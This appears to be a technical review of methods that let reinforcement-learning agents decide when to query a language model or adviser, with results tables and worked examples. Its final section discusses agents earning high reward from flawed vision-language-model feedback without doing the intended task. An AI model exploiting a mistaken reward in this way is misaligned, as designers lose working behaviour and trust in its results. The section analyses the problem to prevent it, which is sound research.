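Hu and colleagues tested the rules in five kinds of room. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of the open model Vicuna for the room with coloured keys and the 7-billion version for the others. Each figure below is an average over 500 tests, 100 for each of five training runs.

| Queries per episode; success rate | When an option ends | Every step | Coin flip | When2Ask |
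|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key on the floor | 1.58; 59% | 25.78; 100% | 12.75; 100% | 4.24; 100% |
| Key in a box | 1.58; 59% | 26.78; 100% | 15.30; 100% | 4.33; 100% |
| Key in either place | 1.93; 56% | 30.26; 94% | 16.09; 95% | 3.61; 95% |
| Coloured keys | 2.01; 43% | 61.96; 49% | 23.75; 81% | 3.29; 83% |
| Moving obstacles | 2.29; 43% | 39.49; 94% | 20.70; 93% | 6.94; 92% |

When2Ask made between a fifth and a nineteenth as many queries as an agent that asks at every step, and its success rate was about the same or better. At one second per query, waiting time in the room with coloured keys would fall from about a minute per episode to about three seconds. The agent usually took a few more steps to open the door, for example 29 instead of 26 in the simplest room. It asked most often in the room with moving obstacles, where the situation changes even if the agent does nothing.

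The most revealing comparison is with the coin flip, which succeeded 81 per cent of the time with coloured keys. It was two points behind When2Ask, a gap that could easily be chance. The higher success rate therefore comes mostly from not asking at every step and doesn't require careful timing, but learned timing achieves about the same rate with a seventh of the queries. A random rule that asked equally rarely, at 7 per cent of steps, would test the benefit of timing more directly, but Hu and colleagues did not include one.

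A stronger fixed rule may have been to ask whenever the caption changes. The captions list the objects in view and anything the agent is carrying, so they change only a few times per episode. In Hu and colleagues' example, they change when the agent sees the key, and again by the time it is carrying the key and can see the door. An agent following this rule would probably make about as many queries as When2Ask, without any training. We can't say that training a policy was worthwhile in the grid world until the learned policy beats this rule.

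### Why fewer queries can bring more success

Asking less raised the success rate from 49 to 83 per cent, even though the agent that asks at every step receives every instruction the other agent could have received. This is because a query can interrupt a course of action that was working.

In the room with coloured keys, an agent carrying a purple key may need the yellow one. It has to put the purple key down first, so it turns left to find a free square. The caption is the same before and after the turn, so the model repeats its instruction and the agent gets stuck. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to the caption, which doesn't include the key's position relative to the agent. When2Ask learned not to query the model at this point, so the agent could finish picking up the yellow key.

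A coin flip would often solve the same problem. If the agent needed two steps without a query to finish the manoeuvre, it would have a one-in-four chance on each attempt and a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. This would explain why the coin flip does nearly as well as the learned policy in this room.

Better captions would remove the problem, but a more capable language model might not, because two identical captions don't show that the agent has turned. The asking policy compensates for the poor captions because it receives the observation itself, which contains details the captions leave out.

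Hu and colleagues found a different problem in Habitat, the more realistic simulator, where a robot has to pick up an object, carry it to a sink and put it down.

| Habitat robot | When an option ends | Coin flip | When2Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up the object | 10.8% | 7.6% | 53.6% |
| Carried it to the sink | 2.4% | 1.6% | 46.4% |
| Placed it in the sink | 2.0% | 1.2% | 35.6% |
| Queries per episode | 1.00 | 295.60 | 7.99 |

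The robot's three options, navigating, picking and placing, succeeded 84, 92 and 91 per cent of the time. If these rates still held when the robot combined the options, it would complete the whole task, which requires navigating twice, about 59 per cent of the time. With the fixed rule it completed the task only 2 per cent of the time. The main difficulty is the transition between options. Navigation may end with the robot close to the table but facing where it can't see the apple, and the picking option then fails. When2Ask learned to query during navigation, when the apple was visible. The model then returned "pick", and the robot started picking from a suitable position.

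Deciding when to query by coin flip was useless here, even with almost 300 queries per episode. One likely reason is that the robot resets its arm whenever it changes options, so frequent changes could undo its progress. Timing mattered much more in Habitat than in the locked rooms, so Habitat provides better evidence for learning when to ask.

### What the results leave open

The size of the Habitat gain is uncertain, though. Hu and colleagues trained the asking policy ten times and ran their 250 tests on the best of the ten. The fixed rules had no training runs, so they didn't benefit from such a selection. A gap of 34 points can't be due to luck in testing, but an ordinary training run might do considerably worse than the best one. The fixed rules may also have been unusually weak. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of LLM4Teach, Vicuna directed a similar robot without a learned asking policy,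 and the robot picked up the object 62 per cent of the time, more often than under any of Hu and colleagues' three fixed rules. The two sets of tests may have differed in other ways, however.

When2Ask also requires a good deal of preparation. Experts wrote the options for the grid world, and the Habitat options were trained in advance with reinforcement learning. The grid-world captions came from the simulator's list of objects, and each kind of room had a separate prompt with worked examples. The penalty requires a way to tell whether two instructions are the same, which is easy with a short list of options but harder if the model answers in free text.

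Vicuna is a 2023 model, and current models would choose better options. This would probably improve results under all the rules, and it might also reduce the gap between them wherever the failures came from Vicuna's reasoning.

Better answers matter because the asking policy can't suggest an option of its own. If the model keeps choosing the wrong key, the agent can delay the mistake but not correct it. LLM4Teach's student learns its own actions from the reward, and it reached 94 per cent in a similar room with coloured keys, compared with 83 per cent for When2Ask.

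The low query counts also apply only after training. An untrained asking policy asks much more often, and training took up to 1,000 rounds. If each round contained ten episodes of ten queries, training would use 100,000 queries. In the simplest room, the trained agent saves about 22 queries per episode compared with asking at every step, so it would need about 4,600 episodes to save as many queries as training used. A learned asking policy makes most sense for an agent that will operate for a long time in situations where it can't learn to do without the model.

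### Rewarding a good answer

The reward in When2Ask depends on whether an answer was new and how the episode went, not on whether it was right. Karimpanal, Semage and colleagues (2023) grade the answer itself in *LaGR-SEQ*. In one of their tasks, an agent learns to stack eight red and blue cubes from largest to smallest. During training, it can send an unfinished stack to GPT-3, which predicts the finished one. If the prediction is good enough, the agent follows it.

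A second agent decides whether to send the query. In the stacking task, it receives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for not asking. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward for asking is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. The second agent should therefore learn to ask whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Karimpanal and colleagues treat each decision separately, so this agent doesn't have to consider how a query might affect later steps.

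The models' accuracy depended on how much of the stack they received. Neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 could predict the intended pattern from only the first cube or two. At the lowest randomness setting, both predicted it correctly once the stack included more than 35 to 45 per cent of the cubes. GPT-3 failed again when it received the complete stack and only had to repeat it, so the second agent had to learn an irregular pattern of successes and failures.

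Learning when to ask reduced the average number of queries per training run from 284 to 126. The main agent learned to stack the cubes just as quickly, so the extra queries apparently hadn't helped.

In a second task, completing a simple image with GPT-4's help, the average fell from 92 to 60, but the numbers varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance. The reward in that task was also 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a useless query did not lower the second agent's reward.

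The main limitation is that the system needs a way to grade every answer. For the stack, a program counts how many cubes are in the right position, so the designer already knows the solution. The approach would be more useful for problems where a solution is hard to find but easy to check.

A correct answer isn't always useful. If an agent is crossing an empty floor, "keep walking" is correct, so LaGR-SEQ's reward would encourage the query, but When2Ask would penalise it as a waste. If the answer is a new instruction that is wrong, LaGR-SEQ penalises the query immediately, but When2Ask does not. Ideally, the agent would consider both how likely the answer is to be right and how much it would change the agent's behaviour. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026) attempts roughly this by predicting the response before each query.

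### Asking when the agent is unsure

*WhatWhen2Ask* (Thirumalai, 2025) uses the agent's confidence in its own choice of action to decide when to ask. The agent, a network that estimates the return from each action, works in a simulated home called HomeGrid. When its confidence is low and advice seems likely to help, it can query two models that accept images, the openly available BLIP-2 and the commercial GPT-4o. The system arranges them in a hierarchy so that it doesn't always need the more expensive one. It filters their hints and adds those it accepts to the agent's observations.

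The success rate rose from 38 to 54 per cent, and the agent queried a model at fewer than 6 per cent of steps. Thirumalai found that the confidence rule, the filtering and the choice between models each contributed. Unlike When2Ask and LaGR-SEQ, this agent decides which model to ask as well as whether to ask. *Learning to Ask* (2026) trains a small language model to decide when to call a larger one.

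However, an unsure agent may not benefit from asking, because the model may be no better informed. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When to ASK* using FrozenLake, where an agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. They measured the agent's uncertainty at each step by running its network 100 times, each time with a random part switched off, and calculating how widely the average prediction was spread over the possible actions. When the uncertainty exceeded a fixed threshold, a Qwen language model chose the action instead.

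On maps of the same size as those in training, the advice did not clearly improve the agent's performance. On a six-by-six grid, the agent earned an average reward of 0.93 by itself and no more with advice from any of the models. The language models almost never reached the goal alone on the test maps. The agent and model together did better when the agent had to transfer what it had learned to a new setting, reaching a reward of 0.95.

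The best threshold depended on the language model giving advice. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters needed a threshold above 0.9 to keep out unreliable advice, while the 72-billion-parameter model worked best below 0.55. On one map size, this model's best threshold was so low that the agent asked at nearly every step. Monteiro and colleagues found these values through 22 separate searches. A designer who replaces the language model will probably need to tune the threshold again, even though the agent's uncertainty hasn't changed.

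### Learning when to plan

An alternative is to give the uncertainty to a policy trained to choose what to do. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) does this for an agent that can either react immediately or stop to plan. The planner is A\*, a standard search algorithm, with a perfect model of the environment, rather than a language model. The decision is still similar to whether to query a language model, because planning gives better actions but takes more time.

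The agent reacts using four small networks trained on the planner's actions on half of the tasks. For grid worlds, its uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction, the same quantity that Monteiro and colleagues compare with a threshold. A separate policy receives this entropy, the distance to the goal, the agent's previous choice and a short history of all three. It then chooses either one reactive step or a short, medium or long plan.

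Every action takes one unit of time, and each step of planning adds half a unit. Ten reactive steps therefore take 10 units, and a ten-step plan takes 15. In Door Key, the learned policy took 25.1 units on average to reach the goal. Always making medium-length plans took 27.2, and always reacting took 135.2. The benefit was greater in a box-pushing puzzle, where the learned policy took 24.3 units and the best fixed choice took 44.7.

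Uncertainty was important but not enough on its own. Across five environments, removing it from the policy's input raised the average cost from 24.1 to 36.8, while removing the history raised it to 43.5. The history probably helps the agent notice that it is stuck, which may happen even when its networks agree on what to do next. In Door Key, the distance to the goal mattered more than either, but an agent exploring an unknown room wouldn't normally know that distance.

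Labiosa and Hanna also let the reactive networks learn from the planner's actions during training. At first the agent planned in unfamiliar situations, and each plan gave the networks examples of what to do there. As the networks learned, their uncertainty fell and the agent planned less. In all three environments tested, including Door Key, it eventually stopped planning. When2Ask has no equivalent, because its agent doesn't learn to choose options itself.

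Replacing the planner with a language model would make this arrangement riskier. A\* with a perfect model gives reliable examples, but a language model can repeat the same mistake. Four networks trained on the same wrong answers will come to agree, so their uncertainty will fall just as it does when the answers are right. The agent could then stop asking in situations where it had learned the wrong answer.

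## How can the value of an answer be estimated before paying for it?

An agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether it should query a language model, because the agent may be unsure about things that don't affect its next move. Suppose it enters an unfamiliar room and has two equally likely estimates of what its actions are worth. In one, turning left is worth 0.2 and turning right 0.1. In the other, left is worth 0.8 and right 0.7. The agent is very unsure how much reward to expect, but left is better under both estimates, so learning which one is correct wouldn't change its choice.

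Suppose that in a familiar room, turning left is certainly worth 0.5, and turning right is worth either 0.3 or 0.6 with equal probability. The agent is much less uncertain than in the unfamiliar room. Without advice it turns left, because turning right is worth only 0.45 on average. If it knew which value was correct, it would turn right half the time and earn 0.55 on average. The information is therefore worth 0.05, and the agent should query the model if doing so reduces its reward by less than that. A threshold on uncertainty, like the one Monteiro and colleagues tuned for FrozenLake, could easily trigger a query in the unfamiliar room and none in the familiar one.

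### The price of thinking

This way of valuing information is much older than language models. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Howard's information value theory of 1966. Two years later, Matheson and I. J. Good separately applied the idea to computation, arguing that a program should compute further only if the likely improvement in its decision outweighs the resources used. Good wanted to use this to control search in chess. Between 1988 and 1991, Russell and Wefald treated the choice of what to compute as a decision problem and tested their approach on Othello. Choosing computations this way is usually called metareasoning. A query to a language model fits the same framework because it uses resources and may change what the agent does.

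*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's definition of the value of a computation. It is the expected improvement in the decision if the program performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The optimal continuation is hard to work out, so a common shortcut assumes the program will perform at most one more computation before it acts. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal rule continues computing whenever this one-step rule does. But the one-step rule often stops too early, because it can take several results to change a decision.

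For example, an agent can choose a safe action worth 0.5 or a risky one that is worth 1 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. An adviser who is right 75 per cent of the time predicts whether the risky action will succeed. One favourable answer raises the probability of success to 0.43, which is still below the 0.5 needed to justify the risk. Two independent favourable answers raise it to 0.69. A single query is therefore worth nothing, and an agent following the one-step rule never asks. It would do better to ask once, and again if the first answer is favourable, as long as each query subtracts less than about 0.023 from its reward.

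Hay and colleagues also prove that the optimal number of computations is, on average, at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the familiar room, where perfect information is worth 0.05 and each query costs 0.01, an agent should make no more than five queries on average.

### Advice on a budget

Other research fixes the number of queries in advance and looks for the best moments to use them. In *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), a trained reinforcement-learning agent could tell a beginner what to do only a limited number of times. In Pac-Man, the limit was 1,000 times, about half the steps of one well-played game.

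The simplest rule, early advising, spends the whole budget on the first states the student encounters. Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters. Torrey and Taylor measure importance by the gap between the best and worst actions in the teacher's estimates:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

The teacher gives advice only when $I(s)$ reaches a threshold. A third rule, mistake correcting, also requires the student to announce its intended action, and the teacher gives advice only if that action is wrong. If the student cannot practically do this, the teacher can try to predict the action from the student's past behaviour. This worked well in Pac-Man, where the predictions were mostly right, but not in Mountain Car, a simple driving task where about half of them were wrong.

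When the Pac-Man teacher and student were of the same kind, importance advising was slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better still. One type of student did not benefit significantly from early advising but did well when mistake correcting spread the same amount of advice over about 100 games. The timing of advice therefore mattered. The comparison was fair in giving every rule the same budget, but it favoured the more complicated rules a little because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each of them and reported the best. In two other Pac-Man pairings, early and importance advising were statistically indistinguishable.

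Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied how to choose a teacher, also in Pac-Man. They found that both a teacher's average score and the variation in its scores relative to that average were important for judging the quality of its advice.

Early advising has been hard to beat since neural networks replaced the simpler learners of 2013. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons. Good early examples stabilise the estimates on which all later learning builds. A student that follows its teacher for many consecutive steps is also more likely to reach distant states that isolated advice would not get it to. For example, an agent that needs ten correct moves to open a door gains little from help with every fifth one. However, a small budget can run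 out before the student reaches the states where advice matters most, as *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) points out.

İlhan and colleagues use distillation to extend a limited advice budget. A small network learns to imitate the advice, and the student reuses the imitated advice in states similar to those it has already asked about. This improved learning significantly in three Atari games, even though the student simply used its budget at the start.

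Mistake correcting works because advice is valuable only when the choice matters and the advice would change it. Torrey and Taylor's teacher could judge the first condition well because it had already mastered the game. An agent that queries a language model has to judge both conditions itself, and its estimates are least accurate early in training, when advice could help most.

### Predicting the answer

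Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) propose a way to do this in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*. Before each possible query, a small predictor estimates how likely the language model is to name each action, or to return something unusable. It learns from the answers the agent has already paid for. For every possible answer $y$, the agent then works out $d(y)$, the action it would take after receiving that answer, which may mean ignoring it. It averages the estimated values of these actions and subtracts the value of its fallback action $a^0$, which is what it would do without asking:

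$$\hat\Delta=\sum_y \hat p(y)\,\hat Q\big(s,d(y)\big)-\hat Q(s,a^0)$$

The agent queries the model only if

$$\hat\Delta-\beta\ \ge\ c$$

and some of its budget remains. The price $c$ is in the same units as the reward, and $\beta$ is a margin for error in the estimate.

Suppose the fallback action is worth 0.60. The predictor gives a 70 per cent chance that the model will suggest an action worth 0.80, a 20 per cent chance that it will suggest one no better than the fallback, and a 10 per cent chance that it will suggest one worth 0.30.

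| Predicted answer | Probability | Value if the agent can reject bad advice | Value if it always obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better action | 70% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No better than the fallback | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bad action | 10% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The expected gain is 0.14 for an agent that can recognise and reject the bad action, and 0.11 for one that always follows the advice. Subtracting a margin of 0.05 leaves 0.09 for the first agent and 0.06 for the second. The first should therefore ask at a price of 0.08 but not at 0.10, and the second should not ask at either price.

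This one-step rule can miss cases where only a second answer would change the decision. This limitation probably matters less with a language model than with independent advisers because, as Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan note, repeated queries with the same prompt tend to reproduce the same mistake.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent judges the suggestions by its own estimates. In the experiments with real language models, an answer only proposes an action and does not change the agent's beliefs about the environment. If the fallback already has the highest estimated value, no proposal can look better, so the estimated gain from that step is zero. A gain can appear when the fallback is another action, such as a random exploratory move. The agents in these experiments explored at random most of the time at first and only 5 per cent of the time later, so the rule may have favoured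 early queries for this reason alone.

### Deciding whether to follow the answer

Paying for an answer does not commit the agent to acting on it. The agent keeps a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ on the value of every action, and it follows advice $a$ only if

$$L(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_{a'}U(s,a')-\epsilon$$

To pass, the advised action's lower bound must be within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the highest upper bound of any action. Suppose the tolerance is 0.20, the advised action's value lies between 0.72 and 0.88, and no other action has a higher upper bound. The advice passes because 0.72 is above 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68. If the bounds were 0.60 and 1.00, the central estimate would still be 0.80, but the advice would fail. The agent also checks that the advised action's estimated value is at least as high as the fallback's.

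Because the two decisions are separate, the agent does not automatically follow advice just because it is cheap, and it can reuse a stored answer that passes the test instead of querying the model again. However, the bounds are wide early in training, so the test rejects the most advice when the agent knows least.

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan measured this trade-off by replacing half of the language model's valid answers with plausible wrong ones. The agent followed every wrong answer without the test and a little under half of them with it, but the test also rejected about a third of the correct answers. On balance the test did harm, since agents without it earned 0.022 more per episode on one task and 0.026 more on the other. With a much stricter tolerance, no advice could pass, so every predicted answer led back to the fallback, the estimated gain was zero, and the agent never asked.

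### What the guarantees assume

The paper proves three results, each of which depends on a different assumption.

The result about following advice assumes that the true value of every action lies between its bounds in every state the agent visits. Any advised action that passes the test is then at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best action, because the best action's value can't exceed the highest upper bound, which is within $\epsilon$ of the advised action's lower bound. But with neural networks, the bounds are only approximate and aren't guaranteed to hold everywhere.

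Another theorem limits the total loss over training to the fallback learner's own loss, plus $\epsilon$ for each piece of advice followed and a small term for the chance that the bounds fail. The theorem assumes that the fallback still performs well in the states the advice leads it to. A guarantee for the fallback on its own doesn't ensure this, because advice changes the data it learns from. In a small test environment, the fallback's loss stayed within its theoretical limit, but with advice it grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, faster than without advice.

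The theorem about queries assumes that the estimated gain is always within $\beta$ of the true gain. In the worked example, the true gain would then lie between 0.09 and 0.19. At a price of 0.08, the query can't result in a net loss. At a price of 0.10, the agent doesn't ask and might miss a net gain of up to 0.09. In general, it misses less than $2\beta$ per decision compared with a one-step rule that knows the true gain. The theorem does not cover what happens when the budget runs out or how a query affects later learning.

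The margin therefore has to be both reliable and small. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan copy the simulator at sampled moments and play on from each copy with and without the query. They compare the actual difference with the prediction and choose a margin meant to cover 90 per cent of the errors, which came to about 0.002. In one check it covered 81 per cent of errors overall, but only 47 per cent in states where the predicted gain was positive, the only states where the agent might ask. In most of the sampled states the advice matched what the agent would have done anyway, so the error was zero and the margin looked more reliable than it was. Fitting separate margins for the two kinds of state raised the 47 per cent to 85.

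The theorem requires an allowance for the limited number of sampled answers, which brings the margin to about 2.14. An episode earns at most 1, so no answer can be worth that much, and an agent using the guaranteed margin never asks. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 0.01 would take roughly 46,000 times as many samples.

Estimating the gain is easier when past decisions can be checked against known answers. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, apply a similar test to a language model that can either answer a factual question directly or first look something up. Looking it up multiplies the reward by a discount $\gamma$, so it is worthwhile when

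$$\gamma\,p_{\text{lookup}}\ \ge\ p_{\text{direct}}$$

where the two probabilities are the chances of a correct answer. If a lookup gives 90 per cent accuracy and $\gamma$ is 0.8, the model should look up any question that it has less than a 72 per cent chance of getting right. The model's stated confidence was useless for this at first, differing from its real accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. After a simple correction fitted to practice questions, the gap was 3 points.

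### Results in BabyAI

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan tested their method in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions. In GoToObj the agent has to reach the only object in a room, and in GoToLocal it has to pick out the right object among several. The advisers were the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024. Each result is an average over 20 training runs of 60 episodes, and all agents began from the same partly trained network. The table gives the average reward per episode and the number of queries per run with the smaller adviser.

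| Rule for asking | GoToObj reward | Queries | GoToLocal reward | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Estimated gain, no margin | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| Estimated gain, measured margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |
| Estimated gain, guaranteed margin | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |

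On GoToObj, the method with the measured margin earned 0.029 more than never asking, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.016. With the larger adviser, the gain was 0.030, from 82 queries. Both gains are statistically significant and took over 97 per cent fewer queries than always asking. On GoToLocal, neither adviser had a detectable effect, but the agent still made about 60 queries, so the rule failed to prevent wasted queries.

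Always asking was worse than never asking on both tasks. The advisers often suggested poor moves, and following them at nearly every step overrode a policy that was improving on its own. The larger adviser's suggestions were hardly better than the smaller one's. A current model would probably give much better advice, which could change the ranking of the rules.

The gain on GoToObj is about 30 per cent, but from a very low base, since even the best agent earned only 0.122 out of a possible 1. The gain also seems temporary. In a longer, 500-episode run, the advantage over never asking had shrunk to 0.016, which could be chance. That run used a slower exploration schedule, so it doesn't show exactly how long the original gain would have lasted.

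The penalty for each query did control how often the agent queried the model. On GoToObj, raising it from zero to 0.01 cut queries from about four per episode to one every two episodes, and at 0.05 the agent stopped asking.

### The same number of queries at other times

To test whether a rule queries the model at the right times, a control has to make the same number of queries at other times. Beating an agent that always asks is very weak evidence of good timing if the advice is worse than no advice, because any rule that asks less often will follow less bad advice and will probably do better, even if it chooses its moments at random. Beating an agent that never asks shows that some of the advice was useful, but not that the rule picked the right moments.

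Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan ran two such controls, one that queried the model at random and one that used all its queries at the start of training. The table shows how much more reward their method obtained than each control, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Advantage over the control | Random timing | Early queries |
|---|---|---|
| GoToObj, smaller adviser | 0.019 ± 0.018 | 0.010 ± 0.018 |
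| GoToObj, larger adviser | 0.003 ± 0.017 | 0.009 ± 0.017 |
| GoToLocal, smaller adviser | −0.014 ± 0.023 | 0.001 ± 0.022 |
| GoToLocal, larger adviser | −0.012 ± 0.024 | −0.003 ± 0.018 |

Only the advantage over random timing with the smaller adviser on GoToObj remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The full method was never distinguishable from the early schedule, which also beat never asking on GoToObj. The intervals are wide enough to allow a modest benefit from good timing, but the experiment gives no evidence of one. Replacing the trained predictor of the answers with one that treated every answer as equally likely made no measurable difference.

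The early schedule had an advantage because it took its number of queries from the method it was competing with. A designer using early advice alone would have to guess that number. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan therefore compared their method with fixed early budgets of 25 to 150 queries on five tasks, choosing each task's budget by what had worked best on the other four. Relative to the best budget for each task, the method lost slightly less reward than the fixed budget did. Its lead was small once they penalized queries, and it used too many queries on the two hardest tasks, where advice barely helped. On GoToObj, 25 early queries, fewer than half the number of steps in a single episode, raised the reward from 0.093 to 0.111, which is well over half of the full method's gain.

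The method did better in a small artificial environment where the true gain from each query could be calculated, closing 47 per cent of the gap between never asking and a reference agent with ideal advice. It used about one query every eight episodes. This suggests that the method's weakness in BabyAI is poor estimates of the gain, rather than the rule of asking when the gain exceeds the price.

Earlier claims about learned timing therefore look less secure. When2Ask had no control that queried the model equally rarely, and LaGR-SEQ could have dropped queries at random without slowing its agent if most of them were unnecessary. Reducing queries is still useful, but a designer who could get the same reduction from a counter that stops after the first hundred queries has no reason to train an asking policy. When2Ask's large gain in Habitat is harder to explain this way, although an early or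 evenly spaced schedule might have done better there than the coin flip.

### Waiting for progress to stall

An agent can ask only when its learning is going badly, without estimating the value of an answer. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika) takes this approach with a system called SPARQ. The paper tests SPARQ on a simulated robot arm learning to pick up a cube. A program stood in for the human adviser and supplied the correct action when asked.

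| Rule for asking | Final success | Share of budget used | Return after paying for queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ and random timing both matched constant advice, SPARQ with half the queries and random timing with slightly fewer. Under the query penalty the study used, always asking was the best choice. Muraleedharan and Anamika explain that the task was too easy to distinguish the rules, because the agent only had to learn a position on a table, it received a steady signal of its distance from the cube, and help was about equally useful at any time. They still prefer SPARQ because it spreads its queries more evenly, which would be easier on a human adviser.

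Harder tasks may not favour SPARQ either. If the only reward comes when a door opens, progress is flat from the beginning, so the agent would query the adviser as soon as each waiting period ended, which amounts to a fixed schedule. A stall also doesn't show that the adviser can help, only that the agent needs help. With the Qwen advisers in BabyAI, a stalled agent could have queried constantly and performed even worse.

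### When evenly spaced feedback is enough

Theory suggests that in some settings, queries don't need to be timed carefully. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study a system that sends each incoming prompt to one of several language models and learns which model best answers each kind of prompt. The queries here are requests for a person or a stronger model to rate the answers, and the system can make only $m$ of them for $T$ prompts.

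Their algorithm requests ratings at regular intervals. When a rating is due, it looks back over all the prompts so far and picks the one whose rating would be most informative. If each rating covers every model's answer to a prompt, the total loss compared with always choosing the best model grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{d\,T}{\sqrt m}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a prompt. Four times as many ratings halve this limit. Wei and colleagues show that even a system that knew all the prompts in advance could not improve on the $\sqrt m$, so regular intervals are close to the best possible.

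Looking back was clearly useful only when each rating covered a single model's answer. With 5,000 ratings for 60,000 prompts, looking back reduced the total loss from 3,021 to 2,296. When a rating covered all the models at once, rating the current prompt worked about as well, and slightly better with only 1,000 ratings.

Regular intervals suit this problem because sending one prompt to the wrong model doesn't affect the next prompt, and the system can still rate an old answer later. Neither is true for an agent looking for a key, because an early instruction can change everything the agent experiences afterwards, and an instruction that arrives too late is useless. Judging recorded play is closer to Wei and colleagues' setting.

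## What goes wrong when the model's feedback is mistaken or exploited?

Well-timed queries don't help if the model's answers teach the agent the wrong behaviour. The model may reward behaviour that doesn't achieve what the designer asked for. Its judgements may change when someone rewords the prompt. Or they may be sensible on their own but produce bad behaviour once the agent combines them with the environment reward. Checking a sample of labels can reveal the first problem but would probably miss the other two.

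### The red pill and the blue pill

A model's feedback can reward behaviour that does not achieve what the designer asked for (a false positive) or fail to reward behaviour that does (a false negative). Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied both errors in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, using agents that follow written instructions. Their rewards came from CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and text into vectors. As in ELLM, the reward is the cosine similarity between two vectors, here those for what the agent has just done and for the current instruction.

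Similarity is a poor test of success because instructions can share almost all their words and still require different actions. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" may have very similar vectors, so an agent that takes the wrong pill can still earn a high reward. Similarity is also a poor measure for sequences of actions. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, an agent can earn much of the reward by only picking up the tool. If the instruction is to turn off the machinery and then perform maintenance, an agent that does these in the wrong order may score just as well.

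Huang and colleagues tested whether models would give low scores to recordings that didn't match their instructions. They took correct pairs and played the recording backwards, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two tasks, or removed one of the tasks. The altered pairs still received high scores, even though the team had further trained the models on recordings of expert play, with similar mismatched pairs included as examples to reject.

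Ordinary accuracy tests did little to reveal the problem. On test examples from Crafter, about 98 per cent of the pairs that the models accepted were correct, yet agents trained on these rewards did badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to learning agents getting into situations unlike those in the expert recordings. The rarity of early successes may also contribute. Suppose a model accepts 97 per cent of successes and 2 per cent of failures. If half of the test examples are successes, 98 per cent of the accepted examples are correct. But if an untrained agent succeeds in only one attempt in a thousand, fewer than 5 per cent of its rewards are correct.

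### The argument that overestimates do more harm

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives damage learning more than false negatives do. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best return an agent can expect from state $s$, and let $h(s)$ be the estimate of that return implied by the model's rewards. A false positive makes $h(s)$ too high, because the agent seems to have finished a step it still has to do, while a false negative makes $h(s)$ too low.

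The argument builds on heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, a framework that Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan published in 2021. The agent trains on an altered task, in which it receives an extra reward of $(1-\beta)\gamma h(s')$ for reaching the next state $s'$, and the discount rate falls from $\gamma$ to $\beta\gamma$. When $\beta$ is 1, this is the original task. Lower values make the agent rely more on $h$. The part of the agent's loss that comes from altering the task, called the bias, is at most

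$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right)$$

where $\tilde V^*$ is the best possible return in the altered task. The first sum follows the best policy, $\pi^*$, and grows when $h$ is too low. The second follows the agent's own policy, $\pi$, and grows when $h$ is too high. Overestimates can therefore feed on themselves, because the agent seeks out states with inflated estimates and then spends more of its time there. If $h$ is "pessimistic" in a technical sense, the second sum is never positive and only the first matters.

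The mathematics doesn't establish the ranking, although the intuition is convincing. It compares only upper bounds on the loss, and underestimates also raise the bound, through the first sum. The pessimism condition is also stricter than it sounds, because it requires every state's estimate to be no higher than the value the agent would get by looking one step ahead and using the estimate there.

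A false negative can break this condition. Suppose the agent is two steps from opening the door, with a discount rate of 0.99. The true value of its state is 0.99, and the estimate is 0.9. If the model wrongly gives the next state an estimate of zero, looking one step ahead gives $0.99\times0=0$. This is less than 0.9, so the condition fails even though neither estimate is too high.

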